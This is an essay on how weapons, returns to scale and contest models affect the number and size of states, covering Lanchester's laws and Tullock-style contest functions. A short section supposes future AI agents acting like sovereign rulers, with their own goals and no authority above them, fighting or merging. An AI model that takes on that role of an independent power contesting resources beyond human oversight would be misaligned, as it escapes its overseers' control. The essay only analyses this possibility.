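# Military technology and the number and size of states, and what the history suggests about AI agents

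## Why weapons might decide how many states there are

The number of independent states has risen in some periods and fallen in others. The United Nations had 51 members in 1946 and 193 at the start of 2012, according to Spolaore (2012) in *The Economics of Political Borders*. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) describe an earlier fall in Europe, from hundreds of statelets and principalities in 1500 to a handful of powerful, centralised states by 1800, though scholars dispute both the counts and war's part in the change. Proposed causes of such changes include trade, language, religion, chance royal marriages and military technology, meaning the weapons and fortifications of a period and the way its soldiers use them.

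The simplest military argument is that the number of states depends on how much advantage size gives in war. If an army of twenty thousand can do far more than twice what an army of ten thousand can, small powers will lose their wars or join a stronger neighbour when they see defeat coming, leaving fewer states. But many small states will survive if defence is easy enough that a modest town behind a good wall can hold out against a king.

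Testing a claim like that requires defining its terms. A *polity* is any organisation that controls force over a territory, such as a kingdom, city-state, principality, empire or modern state. The term is broad because a medieval bishop with his own castle and soldiers did not run a state in the modern sense, but anyone who wanted his land still had to defeat him. *Consolidation* is a fall in the number of independent polities, or a rise in the share that the largest of them hold. These usually happen together, but if an empire conquers half a continent while the other half breaks up, the number of polities may rise even as the largest one grows. *Plurality* is the lasting coexistence of many independent polities.

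*Returns to scale in war* describe how fighting strength changes when polities or armies pool their resources. If returns are increasing, a doubled force is more than twice as strong. This can happen on the battlefield, where the larger army brings more weapons to bear on each enemy soldier. Pooling can also save money, since a fortress that guards a valley costs the same whether ten villages or a hundred lie behind it, and each taxpayer in the larger polity pays less for the same protection. Technology can also extend the area that one army can cover. Eloranta and Hoffman write in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of quantitative work on the subject, that gunpowder let armies attack and defend larger territories. Spolaore concedes that these economies of scale are hard to find in modern budgets, since alliances blur the figures and the United States pays for part of the defence of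 smaller countries.

The *minimum viable size* is the size of the smallest polity that can pay for a defence good enough to survive. It depends on the price of weapons and on how rich and hostile the neighbours are.

### Cheap attack is not the same as an advantage for the large

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the *offence-defence balance* as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1, and defence has the advantage.

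Weapons that help attackers can also help small powers survive, by letting them deter larger ones. Imagine a coast with a kingdom that can spend 1,000 coins a year on war and a port town that can spend 100. Both can build fire-boats, which burn docks. Each boat costs one coin, and a harbour needs two coins' worth of chains and watchtowers to stop it, so the balance is 1:2 in the attacker's favour. A fire-boat works as well alone as in a fleet, so the town, with a tenth of the kingdom's money, gets a tenth of its attacking power. The kingdom must then spend 200 coins, twice the town's whole budget, to make its own harbour safe. The town cannot protect its own docks, but it can credibly threaten to burn the king's, and a king with a lot of shipping may decide to leave it alone.

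Suppose a train of siege guns has the same ratio as the fire-boat, so that 300 coins of guns bring down 600 coins of wall, but 300 coins is the price of the smallest train that works. The kingdom can afford three trains. The town cannot afford one, and its 100 coins of wall fall to the first that arrives. The offence-defence balance is the same as with the fire-boat, but the town cannot survive because returns to scale have changed.

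A weapon that helps defenders can do the same damage. Suppose a new type of fort can withstand an attack costing ten times as much as the fort, but the cheapest one costs 150 coins. The fort strongly favours defence, but the town can't afford one, and the minimum viable size is now larger than the town. Two such towns on the same bay could build one together, and it would withstand everything the kingdom can spend. That would give them a reason to become one polity, or at least close allies.

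The same point appears in writing on computer security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and attacks on organisations whose defences lag behind the best, notes that whatever the balance between attack and defence, it follows trivially that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. A favourable ratio therefore helps only those who can and do spend money.

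A kingdom with fire-boats might ruin a neighbour by burning its docks without ever annexing the town. If the town still governs itself, the number of independent powers stays the same. Burning the docks and taking the town are different objectives, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that one should often speak of *an* offence-defence balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors.

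The ratio may also change when both sides spend more, a possibility Garfinkel and Dafoe examine. Their simplest case is a wall along a border. An attacker goes through whatever gap remains, so the money that closes the last gap does far more for the defender than the money that built the first half. Their real example is France in 1940. The Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along part of the eastern border, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and German forces exploited the omission. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. The example is open to doubt, because it doesn't show how well France would have used the extra money, but the general point stands. This effect differs from returns to scale in war, which concern one side pooling resources while its rival stays as it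 was. So evidence that wars were getting bigger and more expensive for everyone does not by itself show that small powers were falling behind.

### Conquest, merger and inheritance

How much weapons matter also depends on how a polity comes to an end.

Weapons most obviously affect the number of states through conquest, since anything that makes large forces disproportionately strong makes conquest by large states more likely. But a conqueror also needs an administration. In *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations*, which analyses states much as others analyse firms, the economist Rosa points out that an army can seize goods by pillage but cannot levy regular taxes. Taxation needs a permanent administration that stays in one place, while an army has to move. A ruler who wins a battle therefore needs officials as well as soldiers to make the land part of the state.

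Merger means that two or more powers become one by agreement. Weapons can bring this about without a battle by changing how each party expects to fare alone, and they may belong to a power outside the union. Machiavelli wrote long ago that "the cause of union is fear and war". Spolaore (2009), in *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, makes the economic argument that bigger and more centralised unions have an advantage in providing defence when external threats are large, and that the incentive to form them weakens when conflict recedes. He cites the political scientist William Riker for the view that military threats and opportunities were key to the formation of federations, and gives the United States, Switzerland and Germany as examples. The German case shows that merger is hard to distinguish from conquest when the stronger party is also the threat. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866,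 and Bavaria joined by treaty a few years later, well aware of Prussia's power.

Small states can also protect themselves without merging, which weakens the inference from weapons to the number of states. They can form alliances and stay independent or, as some do today according to Rosa, accept a larger state's protection instead of producing their own defence. A weapon that made every small army useless would then leave the number of states unchanged, as long as small states could rely on another state's army.

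Of the ways states combine or divide, inheritance has the least to do with weapons. Charles of Habsburg became ruler of both Castile and Aragon in 1516 because his grandparents had married each other, and James VI of Scotland gained the English crown in 1603 because Elizabeth I had no children. Inheritance could also divide states, as when Charlemagne's grandsons split his empire in 843. Force came in when neighbours objected to what an heir stood to receive. The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714) was fought over a will, and by Eloranta and Hoffman's figures it involved between 450,000 and 500,000 men. Some of the small European states that disappeared in the age of cannon did so through marriage, which makes it harder to credit cannon with their disappearance.

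### What stops states from growing

Spolaore observes that if only economies of scale mattered, one world government would be most efficient. There has never been one, so size must also have disadvantages. These come from distance, administration and the difficulty of ruling people who want different things.

Distance makes protection uneven. A state sacrifices its border regions first when an enemy invades, and Rosa cites work by Ulrich Blum and Leonard Dudley in which military control costs more the further it has to reach. A province three weeks' march from the capital pays the same taxes for less safety.

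Administration costs more because each added layer of officials loses some of the information passing through it, and because officials have interests of their own. Economists call this an agency problem. Tax records give some idea of how serious it may have been. Eloranta and Hoffman report that in the seventeenth century western European rulers apparently collected far more tax per head, measured in silver or in days of unskilled labour, than those of China or the Ottoman Empire did, and that the gap probably widened after 1700. Differences in income or in the frequency of war do not explain it. They suspect agency problems in very large states, together with western Europe's reliance on representative assemblies, which granted taxes in return for a share of power. The central accounts of the two empires may leave out taxes that officials raised and spent locally, but they think this is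 unlikely to close the gap. If that is right, a state with ten times the people could have much less than ten times the army, so its power cannot be inferred from population alone.

Citizens of one state must share one set of laws, one foreign policy and usually one or two official languages, whether they like them or not. Spolaore notes that a society can only gain if some people like turkey sandwiches and others chicken, because each can buy their own, but nobody can buy a private foreign policy. Adding a region with a different religion or language therefore tends to add people whom the common policy suits badly. This is hard to check by comparing large countries with small ones because, as Spolaore points out, peoples who differ a great deal may already have sorted themselves into small states. Small states might then turn out to be the more diverse ones, but it would be a mistake to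 conclude that expanding a state makes it less diverse.

According to Rosa, a ruler who cares about revenue will expand as long as the added revenue exceeds the added cost. Weapons change how much it costs to take and hold land, and how much subjects will pay for protection. Open trade can also increase the number of states without any change in weapons, because a small country that can sell to the whole world has less need of a large home market. But in the model of *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, defence may cost more per head in smaller countries, which have to deal with potentially more regional conflicts, so the savings from a more peaceful world may be smaller than expected.

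### Why the question is put to AI agents

Some people who think about advanced AI expect that AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting on their own, could one day be in roughly the position rulers once were, with separate goals, resources to defend and no authority above them. Such agents might fight, coexist or merge. A *merger of AI agents* is an agreement by which two of them are replaced by, or act as, one agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If one wants forests and the other wants cathedrals, the merged agent might give forests a weight of 70 per cent and cathedrals 30, reflecting what each brought to the merger. One reason to merge is strength in conflict. Where returns to scale are increasing, the merged agent can hold off a rival that would have beaten either of its predecessors. This reason largely disappears where defence is easy. There is no long record of wars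 between AI agents, so the history of states serves as evidence.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would remove much of what makes large human organisations inefficient. Copies of one AGI would share the same values, so they could ask one another for information and trust the answer. Dai added that direct military competition would strengthen the pressure to centralise, and that if one country put everything under a single AGI, the others would find it hard to hold out. In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed about military competition but was much less sure about peacetime, because nothing makes a less efficient country vanish. Dai replied that such a country would still lose influence over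 the long run. If Shah is right, the case for consolidation depends heavily on war, and the history of states offers some evidence about that. It is an imperfect guide, because every state in it had administrative inefficiencies that, on Dai's argument, copies of a single AGI would largely avoid.

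## Lanchester's laws and the advantage of concentrated force

In the autumn of 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a series of articles on military aircraft that gave the best-known mathematical form to the idea that a doubled army can be more than twice as strong. He collected them in the book *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). In two chapters he left aircraft aside to ask why generals put such value on concentration, which means bringing as many soldiers or ships as possible to bear at one point.

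Lanchester's answer was the difference in weapons. A man with a sword parries blows with his sword or shield, and in an unbroken line he faces roughly one opponent at a time. A general who sends twice as many men to that part of the field gains little, because the extra men wait behind the line. A man with a rifle can't parry a bullet, so he protects himself by shooting the people who are shooting at him, and any number of men can fire at the same target at once. Each man in the smaller force therefore comes under more fire than he can return, and the gap widens as his side loses men. Lanchester granted that bows had some of this effect too, and that a large ancient army could press harder and do more damage once the enemy ran.

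### The square law and the linear law

Call the two sides Blue and Red, with B and R soldiers still fighting at time t. Let k be the number of Red soldiers that one Blue soldier puts out of action in a unit of time, and c the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action. If everyone can see and aim at an enemy, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies:

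dB/dt = −cR

dR/dt = −kB

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves dB/dR = cR/kB, or kB dB = cR dR. Adding up these small changes over the whole battle (integrating) gives

kB² − cR² = constant

Under Lanchester's *square law*, a force's strength is the square of its numbers multiplied by the quality of each soldier. The difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts stronger wins, and the difference determines how many of its soldiers survive.

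Now suppose the soldiers can't see individual enemies and fire into an area where they know the enemy to be. A shot is more likely to hit someone when the area is crowded, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

dB/dt = −cRB

dR/dt = −kBR

Here c and k are rates per shooter and per target. Dividing gives dB/dR = c/k, and so

kB − cR = constant

This is the *linear law*, in which a side's strength is its numbers times its quality. A series of duels gives the same law. If D duels are going on at any moment, Blue loses cD men and Red loses kD per unit of time, so the ratio of losses is again c/k, however many men are waiting to fight.

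Suppose that 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 1,000 Red soldiers of equal quality, but Red arrives in two halves, the second only after Blue has destroyed the first. Under the square law, Blue has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left after the first fight and √(866² − 500²), or about 707, after the second. Blue has destroyed an army of its own size and lost 293 soldiers. If all the Red soldiers had arrived together, the two armies would have destroyed each other. Under the linear law, Blue has 500 soldiers left after the first fight and none after the second. The armies destroy each other, as they would have in a single battle, so splitting up makes no difference to the result.

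The square law also means that an outnumbered force needs much more effective soldiers to compensate. Two forces are equal when kB² = cR², so if Blue has 1/N of Red's numbers, k must equal N²c. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers nine times as effective, compared with three times under the linear law. Lanchester's example is a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 that dividing by sixteen would suggest. Each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would otherwise spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen in total.

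If the enemy can't pick out individuals, each machine-gunner is worth nearly sixteen riflemen. In the autumn of 1914, Lanchester's assumptions led him to the alarming conclusion that the larger force should close the distance almost regardless of losses. Suppose 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen at long range, where both sides fire into an area. The riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner they hit, so they are wiped out while 25 gunners are still standing. But if the riflemen charge to close range and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000.

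### Tests on real battles

Lanchester took his evidence from famous campaigns. Near Verona, Napoleon beat two Austrian armies before they could join, and in 1796 the Archduke Charles of Austria did much the same to the French generals Jourdan and Moreau on the Danube. Lanchester's most detailed case is Admiral Nelson's plan, written shortly before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. Under the square law, the fleets' strengths would be 1,600 and 2,116, so he would lose a battle between the full fleets. He planned to send 32 ships against the 23 in the rear half of the enemy line, while the other eight kept the front half from coming back to help. The 32 would have had almost twice the strength of the 23, and about 22 of them would have survived to meet the remaining 23.

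The arithmetic comes out neatly, but it describes a plan for larger fleets than those that eventually met. A list of victories by concentrated armies also leaves out the concentrated armies that lost. Cases like these are reasonable evidence that splitting up is dangerous, but weak evidence that strength grows with the square of numbers, because splitting up would also be dangerous if strength grew with some lower power. Mikhail Osipov, a Russian who published similar equations in 1915, studied many historical battles and found that a power of two suited the smaller ones but a power of 3/2 suited the larger ones, according to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010). With a power of 3/2, Blue would finish the example above with about 441 soldiers instead of 707.

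Later analysts write Blue's rate of loss as cRᵖBᵠ and Red's as kBᵖRᵠ, and fit the exponents p and q to recorded casualties. The exponent p measures how strongly losses depend on the number of shooters, and q how strongly they depend on the number of targets. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. Dividing one rate by the other, as before, shows that strength grows with numbers to the power p − q + 1. Analysts also test a *logarithmic law*, with p = 0 and q = 1, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. The power is then zero, so extra soldiers give no advantage in the exchange of casualties.

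The best-known success for the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces took in February and March 1945. Engel had daily American casualties, the dates on which American troops landed, and a starting figure of 21,500 Japanese soldiers. He assumed that nearly all of the Japanese were out of action by the end. He calculated that each Japanese soldier put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, and each American about 0.011 Japanese, so the defenders, in caves and bunkers, were individually about five times as effective. The Americans landed 73,000 men in all, 3.4 for each defender. Had they all arrived at once, the defenders would have needed to be about 11.5 times as effective to match them under the square law.

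Engel judged by eye that his curve matched the record. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work with a computer that tried billions of combinations. Engel's version had an R² of 0.994, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. When Stymfal let the exponents vary between 0 and 1.5, the best pair was p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square law's p = 1 and q = 0.

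That is weaker support than it looks, because the test was easy to pass. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese side, so a model can give the defenders almost any path from 21,500 down to nearly zero. Stymfal found that a wide range of exponents gave an R² above 0.99. All the models also take the known American landings as an input, and those account for much of the rise and fall in the number of Americans on the island. Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle, because the defenders fought almost to the last man, received no reinforcements and never went over to the attack.

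Records of both sides exist for two much larger campaigns: the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the western Allies in the winter of 1944–45, and Kursk, where it attacked the Soviet army in July 1943. Bracken (1995) took ten days of the Ardennes fighting, combined each side's men, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted figure, and searched a grid of exponents. He found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, then reported a much better fit for a square law with extra terms for which side was attacking and when that changed. The Ardennes data therefore do little to show which law is right, because the result depends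 on the days and extra terms included.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained the disagreement that way. Many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, and none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. According to Pincombe and colleagues, all three laws had an R² of around 0.3 for the Ardennes and around 0.1 for Kursk.

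Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, got better results by counting only the units that were fighting on a given day. His R² is for daily losses on both sides, which are much harder to match than the number of Americans left on Iwo Jima, so only figures within the same column of the table below are comparable.

| Law | p | q | Iwo Jima, R² (Stymfal) | Kursk, fighting units only, R² (Dinges) |
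|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

The square law did worst at Kursk, but the exponents are much less certain. Dinges applied Bracken's grid search to the Kursk units in combat and got p = 1.7 and q = 0.5, which would mean that strength grows with numbers to the power 2.2. He then applied a regression method to the same units and days and got p = 0.57 and q = 1.69, which would put the power slightly below zero.

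According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019), US Army analysts tested the Lanchester equations against the Ardennes and Kursk databases, and the equations failed. In a separate comparison, the Dupuy Institute, a research group that helped to build the Kursk database, found that the ratio of forces was related to the ratio of losses in much the same way in battles of 1600–1900 as in those of 1904–1991. This counts somewhat against Lanchester's contrast between ancient and modern war, though soldiers were already using firearms in 1600, and he was mainly comparing guns with swords. Lanchester also expected air combat to follow the square law closely, because machines can attack from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the *Air Power Review*, examined several air campaigns and found that the fighting did not follow the law, but that attack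 and defence differed persistently.

### Why numbers explain so little

The equations assume that every soldier has a target to shoot at. At Kursk, the Soviets had more men, but most of them had no target on most days. On 8 July they had about 482,000 men in combat units on the southern front, and the Germans had about 307,000. By the figures Dinges used, however, the units that were fighting had 146,000 Soviets and 227,000 Germans.

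Even the number of soldiers who were fighting was a poor guide to how much they fired. Pincombe and colleagues found that Soviet losses closely tracked the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers exposed to it. But for most of the battle, the weight of ammunition was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action.

They also found that each side's losses followed its own numbers more closely than the enemy's. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavy losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubted that this could account for the pattern. They also described a study that divided Kursk into phases, such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal. All three laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that used only the average losses in each phase, so what troops were doing mattered more than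 their numbers.

Narrow ground has the same effect as a line of swordsmen, because it limits how many can fight at once. Lanchester quoted Macaulay's poem about three men holding a narrow path against a thousand, and thought such things belonged to the past. On Iwo Jima in 1945, part of the American force spent the first four days taking a mountain at the southern end of the island. Stymfal judges that this did not weaken the main advance, since the northern front had no room for more men. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) puts the limit on concentration at the point where another unit would not have enough space to move and fire, and adds that drones and missiles often make it better to disperse.

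Cover can reverse the result for small forces. Lanchester excluded dug-in troops from his claim that a small force is helpless against a very large one, and combining one equation from each of his pairs shows why. Suppose that R hidden defenders can aim at B attackers, while the attackers can only fire into the area. Then dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −kBR, where c and k measure how effective each side's fire is, and the sides are evenly matched when kB² = 2cR. If one defender hits an attacker every ten hours, and one attacker firing blindly at ground where 100 defenders hide hits a defender every fifty hours, it takes about 316 attackers to match the 100 defenders. On the same ground, it takes 100 attackers to match ten defenders. The smaller garrison requires ten attackers per defender instead of about three, because blind fire hits less often when fewer people are hidden in the area.

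A commander must also be able to direct the larger force. In the sailing fleets Lanchester discussed, the ships at the front of a line could take hours to turn round and help those at the rear, and he suspected that French seamanship around 1780 was so poor that any but the simplest manoeuvre ended in confusion. Supply also limits how far a force can be concentrated, because everything a concentrated army eats and fires has to come up the same few roads.

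Lanchester's result assumes that both sides commit all their forces at the start, so reinforcements can change it. Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 Reds under the square law, and each soldier puts 0.01 enemies out of action per day. Without reinforcements, Blue wins easily. But if Red receives ten new soldiers a day and Blue receives none, Red's strength never falls, and after about 69 days the two armies are equal at 625 each. The new soldiers join a force that is still fighting, so Blue can't defeat them separately. In a long war, the ability to keep replacing losses matters more than the size of the armies on the first day.

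### From armies to states

The exponent still matters a great deal for small polities. Suppose a king has 10,000 soldiers and ten towns have 1,000 each, all of equal quality and fighting in the open. Under the square law, the king loses about 50 men taking one town and about 513 taking all ten, one after another. Under the linear law, he loses 1,000 men per town and his whole army taking all ten, so he might well leave them alone. Under the square law, the towns have a very strong reason to fight together, since their combined 10,000 soldiers would match his.

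Armies can fight together without belonging to one state. Lanchester's own illustration was an army of 50,000 that meets armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If it meets them in turn, the sides are equal, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, they have nearly twice its strength, and about 49,000 of their 70,000 men would survive. The result is the same whether the two armies serve one government or two. The square law favors having troops in the same place at the same time, and allies can do that if they trust each other to turn up, though siege warfare in particular gave them reasons not to.

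A single state can also fail to concentrate its forces. The two Austrian armies that Napoleon caught near Verona served the same emperor, and Jourdan and Moreau both served the French Republic. At Trafalgar, by contrast, two allied navies formed one line. A large state also has more frontier to guard, and its forces may be far apart. Lanchester calculated that if Britain had to keep its battle fleet in two equal parts, too distant to help each other, it would need about 40 per cent more ships for the same security. An empire that has to watch several enemies at once has a similar disadvantage permanently, while a small neighbour can put its whole army on one border.

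Size may help a state more by letting it survive bad battles than by improving its results in each battle. In the fifteen days of Kursk data that Dinges compiled, the Soviets lost about 119,000 men on the southern front and the Germans about 37,000. Yet Hitler called off the offensive, partly because of a Soviet attack in the north and the Allied landing in Sicily. The Soviet Union could lose more than three men for every German and go on fighting, which a country with a tenth of its population could not have done for long.

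## When merging pays in a contest for resources

Lanchester's equations describe battles, but a ruler deciding whether to unite with a neighbour has a broader concern: how much land, trade or tax revenue his polity can expect to hold, given everything it can put into fighting. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. The usual version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning privileges such as monopolies. If n rivals commit resources C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ, the chance that rival i wins is

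pᵢ = Cᵢᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ + … + Cₙᵐ)

The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in resources turns into an advantage in outcome. Suppose one side has 60 units and the other 40. At m = 1, the larger side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, 0.60. At m = 2 it is 3,600 / (3,600 + 1,600), or 0.69, and at m = 4 it is 0.84. At m = 0.5 it is only 0.55. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that pᵢ can also stand for the share of the prize that each side gets, which often makes more sense for states fighting over provinces.

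Decisiveness can be interpreted as a measure of how little luck matters. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), reports a derivation in which each side's performance is its quantity of arms multiplied by a random factor. The less the random factor varies, the higher m is, and the more reliably the better-armed side wins.

Setting m = 2 is different from assuming the square law. In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, so, as Hirshleifer points out, they correspond to an infinitely large m. Luck is only part of the difference, because m describes a whole war rather than a single battle. A king can win every field battle and still leave the war undecided if he is stuck outside town walls until winter. There are also no good measurements of m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions when they wrote,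 so the values of m used here are illustrations.

Decisiveness is also separate from the advantage of defence. To represent a defender's advantage, economists add a weight φ between 0 and 1:

p₁ = φC₁ᵐ / (φC₁ᵐ + (1 − φ)C₂ᵐ)

With φ = 0.75, a defender at m = 1 has an even chance against an attacker with three times its resources. At m = 0.5 it has an even chance against nine times its resources, but at m = 2 only against 1.7 times. The same wall therefore helps a small power much more when m is low. Teng (2012), in *Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government*, gives an offensive advantage as an example of something that raises m. That may often be true, but a weapon can favour attackers without favouring the side with more resources, as the fire-boats did.

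### Three rivals, two of whom merge

Suppose three polities with equal resources contest a prize, and each has a one-third chance of winning. Two of them merge, giving them twice the outsider's resources. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources raised to the power m, the merged polity's chance is 2ᵐ / (2ᵐ + 1). The partners' combined chance before merging was 0.67. Merging raises it to 0.80 if m = 2, leaves it unchanged if m = 1, and lowers it to 0.59 if m = 0.5.

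Merging raises the partners' joint chance of winning if m is above 1 and lowers it if m is below 1, because (a + b)ᵐ is larger than aᵐ + bᵐ only when m is above 1. This holds however many rivals there are and however unequal the partners are. If two of ten equal polities merge, their joint chance goes from 0.20 to 0.33 at m = 2 and to 0.15 at m = 0.5.

At m = 2, the merger cuts the outsider's chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.20, although the outsider has lost no soldiers. This gives it a good reason to find a partner or join the other two, so one merger encourages another.

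The result for m = 0.5 is somewhat suspect. If merging lowers a polity's chances, splitting should raise them, so a king could strengthen his kingdom by declaring its two halves independent while still commanding both, which would not work in reality. The formula makes sense at low m only if the polities are separate centres of resistance, so that an enemy who defeats one still has to start again with the other.

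Hirshleifer proposed a second formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

He thought the ratio form suited a near-ideal battlefield, with full information and no hiding places, and the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Under the difference form, the case for merging depends on how large the forces are. With k = 0.04 and three rivals of 10 units each, two that merge have a joint chance of 0.60, which is worse than the 0.67 they have if they stay apart. With 50 units each, merging gives them 0.88. If the difference form is closer to the truth, the same weapons that leave small, poor polities separate could lead large, rich ones to merge.

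### When the rivals choose how much to spend

The three-rival example assumes that everyone's effort is fixed and that the merged pair never quarrels. Both assumptions matter a great deal.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each rival chooses how much to spend on arms and pays that amount whether it wins or loses. Two equal rivals each spend m/4 of the prize's value, so at m = 1 they together spend half its value. The table extends the model to three rivals, with a prize of 100 and m = 1. If spending were fixed, a merger at m = 1 would change nothing.

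| Arrangement | Joint chance of the two partners | Net gain of each partner | Net gain of the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 67% | 11 | 11 |
| Two merge under one treasury | 50% | 12.5 | 25 |
| Two ally, each pays for its own arms, and they split the prize equally | 33% | 11 | 44 |
| Two ally, each pays for its own arms, and they fight over the prize if they win | 20% | 3 | 64 |

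The merged pair wins less often than before but still gains, because it no longer needs the arms the partners had aimed at each other. Their combined spending falls from 44 to 25. In this version merging benefits the partners when m is above 6/7, or about 0.86, so the threshold is slightly lower. The outsider gains more than either partner, so each of the three would like the other two to merge, which is the opposite of the race to merge at m = 2 with fixed effort.

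The allies do worse because of free-riding. Each ally supplies all of its own soldiers but gets only half the benefit, so it sends fewer. If the allies also expect to fight over the spoils, victory is worth only a quarter of the prize to each, because each expects to win half but use up a quarter fighting its partner. They therefore put little effort into the first war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a result by Skaperdas that, with three rivals, an alliance makes its members strictly better off only if m is above 1. The third row of the table is the boundary case, where allies do exactly as well as they would alone.

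A merger that leaves its members competing for power inside the new state may therefore be worth little more than a bad alliance. *Production Conflict Models* assigns separate levels of decisiveness to fighting within groups and fighting between groups. This is useful because a state's cannon may settle its wars with neighbours while its own factions bargain for decades in an assembly.

These calculations assume that arms are one expense among others. A polity facing extinction may spend everything it has, and fixed effort then describes it better. In peacetime rivalry, the smaller side may make up for its size by spending a larger share of its resources. In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two equally productive rivals divide their resources between arms and production, and the winner takes everything that both produce. Each spends m/(m + 1) of the two sides' average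 resources on arms. With 60 and 40 units and m = 1, both spend 25 and have equal chances of winning. The larger side has no advantage in the contest because it has more to lose by neglecting production. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power.

The paradox holds only when m is low enough. At m = 2, each side spends about 33, which is five-sixths of what the smaller one has. At m = 4, each spends 40, so the smaller side produces nothing. Above that, the smaller side can't match the larger side's spending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result may not hold if production works differently, for example if each extra unit of a side's effort yields less than the last.

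### Many contenders without a ruler

Hirshleifer also asked when many contenders can keep competing without one of them taking over. He used *anarchy* for situations where participants can seize and defend resources with no higher authority to regulate them. His examples in the book version of *Anarchy and its breakdown* include relations between nations, gang wars in Chicago during Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He distinguished anarchy from chaos because anarchy can be quite orderly and stable.

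*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) gives two conditions for anarchy to last. Fighting effort must have strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m), and every contender's income must stay above what it needs to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy can break down into a hierarchy, in which some contenders rule others, or into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves around too much to be worth defending.

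A simple example shows the effect of m. Suppose two polities divide 100 provinces 60 to 40. Every decade they spend the same fraction of their revenue on arms, fight, and redivide all the provinces according to the formula. At m = 2, the larger polity has 69 provinces after the first decade, 84 after the second and 96 after the third. Even if it starts with only 51, it has 99 after seven decades. At m = 1 the division never changes, and at m = 0.5 the larger polity falls from 60 provinces to 55, then 53, then 51. The example exaggerates the pace of change, since real wars rarely put every province at stake, and a smaller polity that spends a larger fraction on arms will slow its losses.

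The two conditions are connected, because a high m also leads rivals to put more of their resources into arms. In the model with production, two equal polities with 12 units each expect to keep 12/(m + 1) after arming. If each needs 7 to survive, they can coexist at m = 0.5, where each keeps 8, but not at m = 1, where each keeps 6. A merger would let them stop arming against each other, so rivals can have a strong reason to unite even when neither could conquer the other.

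Teng finds that raising m makes evenly matched states spend a larger share of their output on the military. It makes very unequal states spend a smaller share, because the weaker side has little hope of winning and the stronger side has little to fear. He judges that m was low in premodern Southeast Asia, because rough ground and long distances separated the states, but he did not measure it.

A weak polity may even do best by not fighting. In one of Hirshleifer's examples using the difference formula, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on the contest, and the second spends nothing and still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything. The difference formula seems to better fit the many small rulers who paid tribute to an empire and went on ruling.

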